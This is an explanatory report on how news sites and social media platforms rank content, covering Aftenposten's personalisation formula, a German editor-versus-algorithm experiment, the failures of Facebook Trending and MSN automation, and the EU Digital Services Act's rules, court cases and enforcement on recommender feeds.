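The Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten has allowed researchers, including staff of its owner, Schibsted, to publish an unusually exact account of how it ranks stories. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) describes the front page as one long list. Editors place the first four articles by hand and another three or four further down. Software fills up to 90% of the remaining positions.

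The software can only use articles from a pool that editors choose. Rules guarantee a minimum number of certain types, such as opinion pieces, and set how long articles from some sections stay eligible. Each article in the pool gets three scores from 0 to 100. Popularity reflects recent clicks, and performance reflects the article's click-through rate, the share of times it appears on a screen that end in a click. Recency combines the time of publication with a news value, a number journalists assign to show how important the story is. The standard ranking weights them like this:

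standard score = 0.5 × popularity + 0.25 × recency + 0.25 × performance

In 2023 the paper tested a fourth score for subscribers, which estimates how relevant an article is to one particular reader. The other three keep their proportions:

personalised score = 0.8 × standard score + 0.2 × personal relevance

The fourth score comes from collaborative filtering, a method that recommends what people with similar habits have clicked. The software relearns those habits every three hours from the past 21 days of subscribers' clicks. An invented example shows how it can change the order for someone who mostly reads about sport:

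| Story | Popularity | Recency | Performance | Standard score | Personal relevance | Personalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget vote | 60 | 90 | 50 | 65 | 20 | 56 |
| Football transfer | 50 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 95 | 63 |

The weights limit how much a reader's tastes can change the ranking. Personal relevance can give one story an advantage of at most 20 points over another, so it can overturn a lead of at most 25 points in the standard score (20 ÷ 0.8). A story with a larger lead stays ahead for every subscriber.

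The news value that journalists assign to a story has limited influence on its personalised score, because it is only part of the recency score, which makes up 20% of the total. The other 80% depends on various kinds of clicks. Aftenposten's editors have more influence when they choose the pool of stories, place stories by hand or override the rules.

Collaborative filtering works badly for new stories because it relies on clicks they don't yet have. The Dutch financial newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad avoids this problem by comparing an article's author, keywords, length and wording with those of articles the reader has read before, so it can rank a story as soon as it is published. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) describes the system, which uses no demographic data, partly to protect readers' privacy.

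### The German experiment

The largest published comparison of an editor with an algorithm took place at a German news site with more than 20 million visitors a month, no paywall and revenue mostly from advertising. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024) reports the results, and a fuller draft (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) explains the design.

The researchers ran the test for about five months from December 2017. Each time someone opened the homepage, software randomly showed one of two versions. In one, an editor had ordered all the articles, and everybody saw the same page. In the other, the first three articles stayed in the editor's order and an algorithm chose the fourth from the rest of the roughly 80 stories on the page. The other articles kept their order. A reload or half an hour without activity started a new session, so the same person could see both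 versions on one day. Readers did not know about the experiment.

The algorithm used a method that Google engineers had developed for Google News. It predicts which category a reader is most likely to click by combining the reader's own history with what everyone is clicking at the moment. A simplified version of the calculation would be:

predicted interest = (n × reader's own share + 10 × everyone's share) ÷ (n + 10)

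Here *n* is the number of the reader's past clicks, and the 10 is an arbitrary choice for illustration. Suppose sport gets 20% of everyone's clicks. If a new reader's first two clicks are both on sport, the estimate for that reader is 33%. After 90 clicks, 63 of them on sport, the estimate is 65%, and other readers' clicks have little effect on it.

In the experiment, the editor did better with readers who had visited up to three times before, and the algorithm did better from around five visits. After 50 visits, the algorithm's choice got 18.5% more clicks than the editor's, and further visits added little. Aeppel's *New Research Examines Algorithms vs Editors* reports that an earlier draft put the crossover at about ten visits, so that point is not very firm. The algorithm also served readers with mainstream tastes better than those with unusual ones.

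Editors had an advantage when the news was surprising. When talks on forming a German government took unexpected turns in early 2018, political stories in the fourth slot got fewer clicks if the algorithm filled it. Claussen and colleagues found the same for sports stories when German athletes won gold at the Winter Olympics. Those two results are hard to interpret, because the algorithm may have put fewer stories on those subjects in the slot. In a broader and more convincing test, which counted all clicks on the slot, the algorithm did relatively worse on the fifth of days with the largest surges of interest in a topic. Experienced editors also did better against the algorithm than less experienced ones, according to a university press release, *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (Kizielewicz, 2023).

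A programming mistake provided another test. Someone had written the year 2017 into the code, so from 1 January 2018 the algorithm received no new data about individual readers. Its choices then performed 11% worse than the editor's. Nobody noticed for six days, probably because a page with slightly stale recommendations looks normal.

### How large the gain is

The average result depends on which sessions are compared. Across all sessions, the fourth slot got 1.1% fewer clicks when the algorithm filled it. When Claussen and colleagues compared each reader's sessions only with that reader's other sessions, it got about 4% more. The second method leaves out people who visited only once, about whom the algorithm knows least, so it is the better guide for a site with loyal readers. The first number is more relevant to a site that gives every visitor the algorithm's choice, including one-time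 visitors.

Claussen and colleagues estimated that automating the whole page would bring in an extra $18,270 a month, against $7,200 to employ a data scientist. This assumes that every slot would see the same 3.75% gain. The change they tested was in the fourth slot, which receives only about 3% of the site's clicks, so by the same arithmetic it would earn about $550 a month, apart from any effect on other slots. An algorithm may have less room to improve on editors' choices at the top of the page, where editors are most careful.

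The published paper's estimate that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13% is also a calculation. The site would keep the editor's choice where the editor does better, such as for new readers, and use the algorithm elsewhere, but no readers in the experiment saw a page run this way. Researchers who pick the best rule after seeing the clicks may also overestimate how well it would work next time. Dividing the choices this way still seems sound, and it resembles German banks' yellow light for doubtful loan applications.

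The public trial registry entry for *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2019) records more than 100 million user sessions, so chance is unlikely to explain the main results. But the researchers registered the experiment more than a year after it ended, so the entry can't show which comparisons they planned in advance.

### Wider or narrower reading

Claussen and colleagues also found that the algorithm narrowed what people read. They used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. They applied it to reading by summing the squared shares of a reader's clicks that go to each category and multiplying by 10,000, so someone who reads only about sport scores 10,000. The average was about 7,500, and the algorithm raised it by 6%. For a reader with two interests, that is roughly a rise from 85% to 88% of clicks on the favourite. The effect grew with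 repeated visits and was larger for people who had read narrowly before.

The 6% applies to clicks from the fourth slot. The researchers had designed the algorithm to fill that slot with the reader's favourite category, so it was to be expected that those clicks would become more concentrated. The draft calls this a "rabbit hole", which seems too strong for one slot among about 80.

Results from Het Financieele Dagblad help explain why newspapers report opposite effects of personalisation. Lu and colleagues compared five recommended stories with the five that editors highlighted on the front page. The editors' choices included 30% of the articles published each day. One reader's recommendations included only 12%, but all readers' recommendations together included 77%. Personalisation can thus show each reader fewer of the day's articles while bringing more of them to at least some readers.

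The analysis of VG, another Norwegian newspaper, mostly concerns the second effect. VG's editors assemble most of its front page, while an algorithm adds some of the paid articles, choosing those most likely to persuade a particular reader to subscribe. *Empowering Editors*, by Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, examines 272 paid articles from June 2023. It uses the Gini index to measure how unequally articles appeared on readers' pages. The index is 0 if every article appears equally often and approaches 1 if a few take nearly all the space. Editors' choices scored 0.83 and the algorithm's 0.46. Much of this gap arises because editors show everyone the same stories. The mix of topics was almost identical in the two sets of choices.

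The algorithm's stories also had a higher click-through rate, 3% compared with 2%. But nobody assigned stories at random to editors or the algorithm, and the algorithm could not use any article that an editor had already taken. VG's results therefore show that editors and an algorithm can fill the same page, but they don't show which chooses stories better.

In a randomised test lasting 34 days from November 2023, Aftenposten showed about 58,000 subscribers either its standard or its personalised ranking. With the personalised ranking, the stories shown came from a slightly more even spread of sections, and the most popular articles received 84.0% of clicks, compared with 87.6% under the standard ranking. The standard ranking gives half its weight to popularity, so giving more weight to almost any other factor would probably have reduced the most popular articles' share of clicks. Holzleitner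 and colleagues pooled readers when they measured the spread of sections, so that result doesn't show whether individual readers saw a broader mix.

The most direct evidence on politics comes from Denmark. *Algorithmic agenda-setting* (Einarsson, Helles and Lomborg, 2024) studied a tabloid's website during the 2022 general election, when 63,721 readers received personalised recommendations and 16,051 did not. The recommendations led to softer news and less variety in topics, politicians and issues. The effects were small, and some arose indirectly because readers changed what they clicked.

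Einarsson, Helles and Lomborg warn that even a small effect can matter if it systematically gives some kinds of politicians more exposure. A reader would never notice seeing a party leader in 21 stories during a campaign instead of 20, but across the 63,721 readers in the Danish group, that would mean almost 64,000 extra appearances that no editor had decided on.

### What clicks leave out

In Aftenposten's main result, personalisation raised the click-through rate by 14.6%, mostly because readers saw less of the page. Clicks per reader rose by only 1.2%, from 11.79 to 11.92, while the number of articles each reader scrolled past or opened fell by 11.7%. The click-through rate can therefore be misleading on its own. Holzleitner and colleagues interpret the result as readers finding relevant stories sooner, which is plausible and useful to a reader in a hurry. It might be less welcome to an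 editor who wants people to at least glance at the day's other headlines.

A story's position also affects how many clicks it gets, whatever its quality, and more clicks on some stories may mean fewer on others. In a 2010 Google News test that Holzleitner and colleagues describe, better recommendations got 30% more clicks but total clicks on the page did not rise, so the recommendations had apparently drawn clicks away from other stories. People did visit the site 14% more often, which may be a better sign that they liked it.

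A headline such as "Schools closed tomorrow" may be the most useful line on the page even if hardly anyone opens the story. A misleading headline can attract clicks from readers who leave at once. Aftenposten checked for this by counting clicks that readers abandoned within five seconds or after less than a tenth of the article. These made up 1.5% of clicks under both rankings, so personalisation did not seem to favour clickbait.

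Claussen and colleagues defend clicks as a measure by pointing out that editors seek them too. At the German site, editors gave more homepage space to the categories that attracted more readers, and other research finds that important stories tend to draw large audiences. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks editors ignore traffic. But a newspaper most needs an editor's judgement for the exceptions, such as a dull but important report on a pension reform, and a correlation across thousands of stories is weak evidence about those.

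### Putting editorial values into the ranking

A publisher that considers clicks an incomplete goal can add others, such as diversity. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) find a large gap between theories of how news recommenders should support diversity and the technical work on building them. One reason is that software can only use a concept like "diversity" once it has been turned into a number, and different measures can give opposite results, as in the Dutch figures.

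Het Financieele Dagblad started with an easier value. Its journalists and developers agreed that recommendations should be fresh, so Lu and colleagues added a bonus for newer articles:

final score = λ × predicted interest + (1 − λ) × freshness

The researchers set λ to 0.5 and tested the formula on 1,108 loyal readers in late 2019. The list of recommendations changed more between updates, as intended, and they found no significant loss in how well it predicted clicks. The accuracy score was slightly lower in two of the three places where recommendations appeared and higher in the third. With so few readers, the test could have missed a modest loss.

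The freshness formula also measured each article's publication time from the start of the experiment and flattened out as the hours accumulated. By the published formula, the bonus for being one day newer shrank by more than 90% between the second day and the tenth. An editor who had asked for fresher news would have had little chance of spotting this on the page without working through the equation or monitoring the results day by day.

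Lenders that penalise a model for disparities face the same choice of weight, λ, which no experiment can settle. At Aftenposten, a deputy manager from the newsdesk chose the weights with a data analyst, a product manager and the team that builds Schibsted's recommendation software. They capped personalisation at 20% because they feared that readers would otherwise miss big stories outside their usual interests. Other Scandinavian publishers are also cautious. For *Recommended for you*, Møller (2022) interviewed people at all 19 national newspapers in the region and found that most used recommender systems, but only to a limited extent. Some kept parts of the site under editors' control, and others built that control into the software.

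### Facebook's Trending list

Facebook went much further in August 2016. Two years earlier it had launched Trending, a short list of topics that many people were discussing. Software detected sudden rises in mentions, and contract editors wrote a description of each topic. *Facebook Still Has a Fake News Problem* (Ingram, 2016) reports that the editors also filtered out false stories.

In May 2016 a news report alleged that Facebook's Trending list suppressed conservative news. Republican members of Congress demanded more transparency, and Facebook said an internal investigation had found no evidence of bias (Abutaleb, 2016). The company automated the list anyway. Its 26 August announcement, *Search FYI*, said automation would let Trending cover more topics in more countries and leave staff with fewer individual decisions. Lichterman (2016) reports that Facebook laid off 26 contract editors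 and curators and left engineers to oversee the algorithm.

Facebook kept some reviewers to confirm that a topic referred to a current event, so that #lunch would not trend every day at noon. Within two days, the trending list included an invented story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. Facebook apologised and said the topic had met the criteria for trending but should have been flagged as false. A reviewer could have followed the instructions and still approved the topic by taking a burst of posts and articles as proof that the event had happened.

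Facebook had already dropped an earlier safeguard, in which curators compared topics with the coverage of established news organisations. In May 2016, under pressure over the bias allegations, it told the Senate's commerce committee that it would stop relying on lists of outlets to judge what was important. After the Kelly story, Gizmodo pointed out that Facebook had also once had a system to keep false news from trending. The company had responded to complaints about its editors' judgement by removing much of their role, including the checks that caught hoaxes.

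According to Ingram, the Washington Post counted five "indisputably fake" trending stories and three seriously inaccurate ones between 31 August and 22 September. Facebook also promoted an article claiming that explosives had brought down the World Trade Center. Nobody made a similar count for the months before the change, so we can't say exactly how much worse the list became. Still, an editor could easily have caught some of these mistakes, such as a story from a site with "Fakingnews" in its address.

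Instead of bringing back the old team, Facebook began in January 2017 to identify topics by how many publishers were covering them, which made it harder for a single popular hoax to trend. It also stopped personalising the list, promising in *Continuing Our Updates to Trending* (2017) that everyone in a region would see the same topics so that people would not miss important ones. In May, according to its *Update on Trending* (2017), Facebook added stories from several outlets on each topic, chosen partly by their popularity on Facebook and by whether other articles linked to them.

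Facebook closed Trending in June 2018. In *Removing Trending From Facebook* (2018), Hardiman, then head of news products, explained that people found it less and less useful and that it accounted for under 1.5% of publishers' clicks from Facebook on average. The Associated Press, in *Facebook Kills 'Trending' Topics, Tests Breaking News Label* (2018), saw Trending's troubles as an early sign of Facebook's later problems with false news and political balance. Low use may well have been the main reason for closing it, but its reputation for hoaxes also made it hard to defend.

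### Microsoft's MSN

Microsoft's news site MSN mainly republishes other organisations' articles. Until 2020, contract journalists chose the stories, edited headlines, picked photographs and arranged the homepage. In late May of that year Microsoft decided to leave more of this work to software. The Seattle Times reported that about 50 contractors in the United States would lose their jobs, and the Guardian reported that 27 in Britain would lose theirs.

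Within days, the software mistakenly illustrated an article about the singer Jade Thirlwall's experience of racism with a picture of Leigh-Anne Pinnock, another mixed-race member of the band Little Mix. Microsoft replaced the picture and blamed an experimental feature that chose a different photograph from the one at the top of the original article. According to the Guardian, the remaining staff then had to delete stories about the mistake that the software had selected for MSN, and managers warned them that it might publish such stories again. If the software could restore what editors had deleted, they didn't really have the power to override it.

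MSN continued to publish mistakes. In August 2023 a travel guide on the site recommended the Ottawa Food Bank as a tourist attraction and suggested visiting "on an empty stomach". Microsoft denied that unsupervised AI had published the guide and said that a person had reviewed it. A reviewer who read the text should have noticed that a food bank is not a tourist attraction, so the reviewer seems to have approved the guide without checking it properly.

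Two months later, Microsoft's software placed a poll beside a Guardian article about a young woman found dead at a school in Sydney. Readers could guess whether the cause was murder, accident or suicide. Some readers blamed the Guardian, and one said a journalist who had nothing to do with the poll should be fired. Here the moral crumple zone extended to another company's staff. After the Guardian's chief executive complained, Microsoft switched off automated polls on news articles.

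Facebook and Microsoft both made more drastic changes than the Scandinavian newspapers, and neither appears to have published a trial comparing the new arrangement with the old one. They also lacked a limit that applied at the German site and Aftenposten, where the algorithm could put the wrong story in a slot but could only choose from articles that the papers' own editors had already accepted.

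### Newsroom tools and their use

Newspapers have an advantage over most organisations that automate decisions, because someone is already responsible for the result. Norway's Media Liability Act requires a news outlet to appoint and publicly name an editor. If a ranking places an important story too low, the editor is responsible, just as they would be for a poor choice of front page. That seems fair at Aftenposten, since the newsroom helped set the ranking's weights and regularly reviewed the results.

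Editors often have the right to override the ranking, but Holzleitner and colleagues do not report how often Aftenposten's editors do so. A log of overrides, like the one US bank supervisors used to expect from lenders, would show whether editors keep moving the same kind of story up, which would suggest that the ranking undervalues it.

Telling readers how their news is selected has had little measurable effect on their behaviour. Claussen and colleagues asked 1,413 people online to choose among news stories and labelled one as "Recommended for you" or as the editor's choice. Neither label changed what people clicked. On the Dutch platform Blendle, researchers added explanations to recommendations, but readers didn't open more articles. Readers may still have a right to know how a newspaper selects their news, even if knowing doesn't change what they read. EU law requires large online platforms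 to explain their recommender systems.

Readers form their own theories about why they see certain stories. *I must have clicked on something* (Einarsson, Petrucci and colleagues, 2025) examines how people experience news recommender systems. The remark in the title is a natural guess, but it puts the responsibility on the reader. A short note that the newspaper ranks stories by popularity, freshness and past reading would assign responsibility more accurately.

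Correction is the least developed tool. A newspaper can publish a correction to a false statement, but moving a buried story back to the top does not help readers who have already left. The six-day fault at the German site affected recommendations for a great many people, none of whom could have known to complain, so publishers need to find such faults themselves. *From static to dynamic evaluation* (Einarsson and Ørmen, 2025) examines dashboards that would monitor a recommender continuously instead of in occasional studies.

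A dashboard needs a comparison group. The German and Danish experiments both included readers who saw an unpersonalised page, and a newspaper could keep a small group like that permanently. If readers with personalised pages suddenly clicked less than this group, or saw much more of one party leader during an election campaign, the responsible editor could find out within a day. A few thousand people would have a slightly less convenient page, but the newspaper could rotate the group every month.

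## Social media feeds under the European Union's Digital Services Act

A social media platform ranks posts anew each time someone opens the app, so employees could not approve every ranking. The EU's Digital Services Act therefore places the human decisions before and after the ranking. Platforms have to assess the harm their feeds might do, pay for a yearly audit and let users switch to a feed that doesn't rely on a personal profile. People whose posts a platform restricts can ask for reasons and complain.

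The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In the final text that the Council of the EU published in 2022, the main tools are:

| Article | What the platform must do | Does it cover a post that simply ranks low? |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main ranking parameters and make any choice of feed easy to reach | Yes, in general terms |
| 38 | Offer a feed without profiling | Yes, if the user switches |
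| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce risks to society | Yes, through overall effects |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Yes, through the duties above |
| 17 | Give reasons for restricting content, including demotion | No |
| 20 | Handle complaints, not solely by automated means | No |
| 21 | Take part in outside dispute settlement | No |

Users' rights to be given reasons, to complain and to seek outside review apply only when a platform treats content as illegal or against its terms. If nobody sees a video because the software predicted that few people would finish it, its maker has nothing to appeal. The Act relies on disclosure, user choice, risk assessment and audits to oversee ordinary ranking, which determines most of what people see.

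### Explaining the ranking

Under Article 27, a platform must state its most significant ranking criteria in plain language and give the reasons for their relative importance, but it doesn't have to publish numbers.

Twitter, now X, did publish some in April 2023. One of its models estimated how likely a user was to react to a post in various ways, then added up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted chance of each reaction)

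A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5 and a report −369. With invented predictions for two posts, and leaving out the model's other reactions, the formula gives:

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0.195 |
| Angry political claim | 4% | 2% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.211 |

The political claim ranks first, although fewer than half as many people would like it and one viewer in a thousand would report it. A notice that the feed "considers likes, replies and reports" would be accurate, but readers could not tell from it that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. X has since changed its system, so these weights are out of date, but they show how little readers can learn from a list of parameters without the weights.

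### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Users can switch off personalised ranking, at least in principle. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer an option without profiling for every recommender system. The option doesn't have to be chronological, and a list of the country's most-watched videos would presumably qualify. Article 27(3) requires a control that lets users change their choice at any time and is "directly and easily accessible" from the feed.

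Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed, but it was hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed after a user closed them. In April 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator. Meta refused to change the design, and talks failed (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). Bits of Freedom then sued Meta in Amsterdam, using a fast procedure for urgent cases.

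The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025, less than four weeks before a parliamentary election. It reasoned that users who had chosen a feed did not cancel that choice by moving to another part of the app, and that making them choose again at every visit caused "choice fatigue" and conflicted with Article 25, which bans manipulative design. The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and easier to find for Dutch users, or pay a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

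Meta had argued that any order should end with the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri (2026) concludes in *Ineffective by design* that Meta did not intend to comply at all. This conclusion goes a little far, since lawyers often argue one position in case another fails. But Meta's estimate was too long, because most Dutch users had the new controls about three months after the ruling.

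Three months was still too slow for the election, which was one of the reasons for treating the case as urgent. The appeal court suspended enforcement on 28 October, the day before the vote, until the end of the year, so Dutch voters went to the polls with the old design. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, but about 4% of users had to wait until mid-March while it fixed bugs.

In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders on 10 March. Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had breached the Act, saying it would contest the finding in full proceedings. The appeal judgment therefore mainly concerns urgency and penalties, and it supports the lower court's reading of Articles 27 and 38 less than it first appears to. The judges held that the case remained urgent after the election because users' freedom to gather information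 was still at stake.

They also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so it takes in €10 million roughly every half hour. Meta complied anyway, perhaps because openly defying a court would have harmed it more in other ways.

Bits of Freedom lost two smaller points. It argued that a small downward arrow next to "For You" was too obscure, but the court thought users would recognise a drop-down menu. It also objected that people who chose the other feed lost some functions. EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* gives direct access to private messages as an example. The court did not examine this objection because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to it. A platform could therefore obey the order and still make the alternative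 feed less convenient, which would weaken the choice considerably.

A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that the company was confident it complied with the Act (Sterling, 2026, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*). In May, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check how the lower courts applied the law. Fabbri thinks a ruling for Bits of Freedom could influence the whole EU, while one for Meta might bring back the old design.

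Meta also objects that such questions belong to the European Commission and European regulators, not to national courts. The company has a practical point, since courts in 27 countries could each require a different menu. But the Act allows private lawsuits, and the Commission could reduce the risk of conflicting rulings by explaining what Article 27(3) requires, which it had not done by July 2026. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on how often people use such controls. If almost nobody does, a permanent setting would protect the few who want it without changing anyone else's feed.

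### Whether a different feed changes people's views

Experiments in the United States show that changing a feed can substantially change what people see, but the effects on their opinions are smaller and less consistent.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) report on an experiment they ran with Meta during the 2020 election, which gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

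That result gives reason to doubt that a chronological feed would be cleaner, but it comes from an unusual period. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, which probably made the ordinary feed look better than usual in the comparison.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased users' engagement and made some of their political opinions more conservative, for example on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

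The researchers explain the difference partly by whom people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after switching it off. If that is right, Article 38 offers less than it seems to, because a person who turns off profiling after several years will still get a chronological feed full of posts from accounts that the algorithm once recommended.

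For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that worked without X's cooperation. It used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Seeing fewer of these posts made people warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more had the opposite effect.

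The two-point change is small, but it came after only ten days. Re-ranking one type of post is also a more precise test than switching to a chronological feed, which changes many things at once. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed people fewer uncivil posts but more political ones, and the two changes may have offset each other.

A third approach is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's algorithm showed users more angry and hostile political posts than a chronological feed did, and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking by stated preferences reduced the hostility but tended to favour posts from the user's own side, which might give users a narrower view of politics.

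### Risk assessments and the cases against TikTok and Meta

Most people may leave their settings unchanged, so the default feed matters most. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess, at least once a year, how their services affect elections, fundamental rights, minors and people's well-being, among other things. As part of this, they must consider the design of their recommender systems. Article 35 requires them to take effective measures against the risks they find, such as testing and adapting those systems.

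On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breached these articles (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The Commission is concerned about what it calls "rabbit holes", where the feed shows people more videos about sadness, isolation or body image the more of them they watch. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the software treats repeated viewing as a positive sign of interest.

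A simplified model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a share *s* of a user's videos are sad, the user is *r* times as likely to finish a sad video as another one, and the software adjusts the mix in proportion:

new share = rs ÷ (rs + 1 − s)

If 5% of the videos are sad at first and the user is twice as likely to finish them as other videos, their share rises to 9.5% after one update, 30% after three and 63% after five, even if nobody at the company intends it. The share stays at 5% for a user who finishes all kinds of videos equally often, so a risk assessment based only on the average user could miss the problem. The platform could stop the rise by capping any one sensitive topic at, for example, 10% of the feed, much as Aftenposten caps the weight of personal taste.

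It is harder to tell how much of the distress the feed causes. People who are already unhappy may seek out sad videos, and some may find comfort in them. The experiments on X don't settle this, because they tested political attitudes, mostly over short periods. TikTok could test it by capping repetition for randomly chosen adult users and asking them later how they felt. Outside researchers would find such a test much harder to run.

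TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), and had rejected an earlier set just as firmly. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of Digital Services Act* (February 2026), the European Commission wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender system. The Commission had examined TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, reviewed research and interviewed experts on behavioural addiction.

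The European Commission next issued preliminary findings against Meta, on 10 July. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) criticises autoplay, infinite scroll, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), which questions the legal basis of the findings, the Commission wants a recommender that is "less engagement-oriented".

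That phrase is too vague for an engineer to build from. Replacing 5% of the engagement score with users' stated preferences would make a feed less engagement-oriented, but so would replacing all of it. Fabbri suggests that the Commission may prefer to wait for platforms to propose changes, because they could easily challenge its own idea of a proper feed on technical grounds. This is understandable, but it lets a company offer a small change and then wait months for a reply.

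The Commission can be more exact when it objects to a particular feature. In another case from July 2026, it took the view that TikTok should not recommend minors' content to other users through the For You feed at all (European Commission, *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*). An inspector could quickly check whether TikTok had complied.

These findings are preliminary, and the companies can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 over its verification badges, advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not its ranking. It accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026 (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). In January 2026, the Commission extended a separate investigation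 of X to cover the platform's move to a recommender based on Grok, an AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

### What a yearly audit can catch

Under Article 37, a platform must give its auditor access to all relevant data and premises, so the auditor can see things that users can't. The auditor's opinion on the platform's compliance can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is either of the last two, the auditor must recommend changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or justify its refusal. The platform must publish the audit within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information.

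Platforms choose and pay their auditors. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, the Act bans fees that depend on the audit's result, restricts other work for the same client, and bars auditors from auditing the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. An auditor who hopes to keep a large client for up to ten years still has a reason to be lenient.

The Dutch lawsuit suggests that audits can miss problems or fail to get them fixed. The yearly audits required by Article 37 cover Articles 27 and 38, and Facebook and Instagram had been subject to the audit duty for two years when the Amsterdam court ruled. The feed still reset whenever someone reopened the app. An auditor could have found this quickly by using the app. Whether or not any auditor noticed it, the audits had not led Meta to change it.

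Harm caused by a feed's ranking is harder to audit than a missing button. An auditor can confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment about rabbit holes and followed its own procedure, but not that the assessment was right. Checking this would require the auditor to run test accounts or examine the feeds of vulnerable users, and then judge how much repetition is too much. The Commission could help by publishing a standard test, such as one that measures how a new account's feed changes after the user finishes 20 videos about weight loss.

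### Reasons for demotion

Demotion, also known as shadow banning, means showing a post to fewer people without removing it. Article 17 requires a platform that demotes a post to notify the person affected, state the facts it relied on, explain which law or rule the content broke and say whether it used automated means.

In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied the Digital Services Act to X in a case brought by Dutch researcher Danny Mekić. X had made Mekić's account harder to find after its software wrongly linked a post about EU child-protection plans to child sexual abuse. The court found that X had not explained the restriction properly. In a parallel case, the court treated the restriction as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, which also applied to Schufa's credit scores.

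Mekić could sue because he found out about the restriction. People whose posts suddenly reach fewer readers can't easily tell whether the platform demoted the posts or readers were less interested that week. The platform also decides how to classify a low ranking. If it demotes a post for breaking a rule, it owes the user an explanation, but if its ranking model gives all posts of that type a low score, it may argue that it has restricted nothing. Individual users can't compare the two practices, but a regulator with access to the model could.

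### Complaints and the human in Article 20(6)

People can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months after such a decision. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means.

A Verfassungsblog post (2024) argues that this wording may let staff supervise the process instead of reading every complaint. Platforms would like that reading because they handle so many complaints. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that very large platforms decided 45.3 million in the second half of 2025. At five minutes each, these would take almost 3.8 million hours, or the full-time work of more than 4,000 people for six months. That would be a large staff, though the companies involved are among the richest in the world.

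Platforms fully or partly reversed their original decision in 17.7 million of those cases, or 39%. The figure comes from the platforms' own reports, and TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of it. Complaining is therefore often worthwhile, but the 39% can't be applied to all restrictions, because people who think they were treated unfairly are more likely to complain. The figure also doesn't show whether a person made the correction, since software might have reversed many of the decisions with only general supervision by staff.

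As in lending, a human reviewer is more useful when given facts that the software lacked. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeals processes did not let users explain themselves or submit evidence. Given the chance, a user could point out, for example, that a violent video came from a news report or that an insult was a quotation.

### Dispute bodies and their overturn rates

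A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to an outside body of their choice that a national regulator has certified. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. If the body decides in the user's favour, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The decision doesn't bind the platform, but both sides must take part in good faith.

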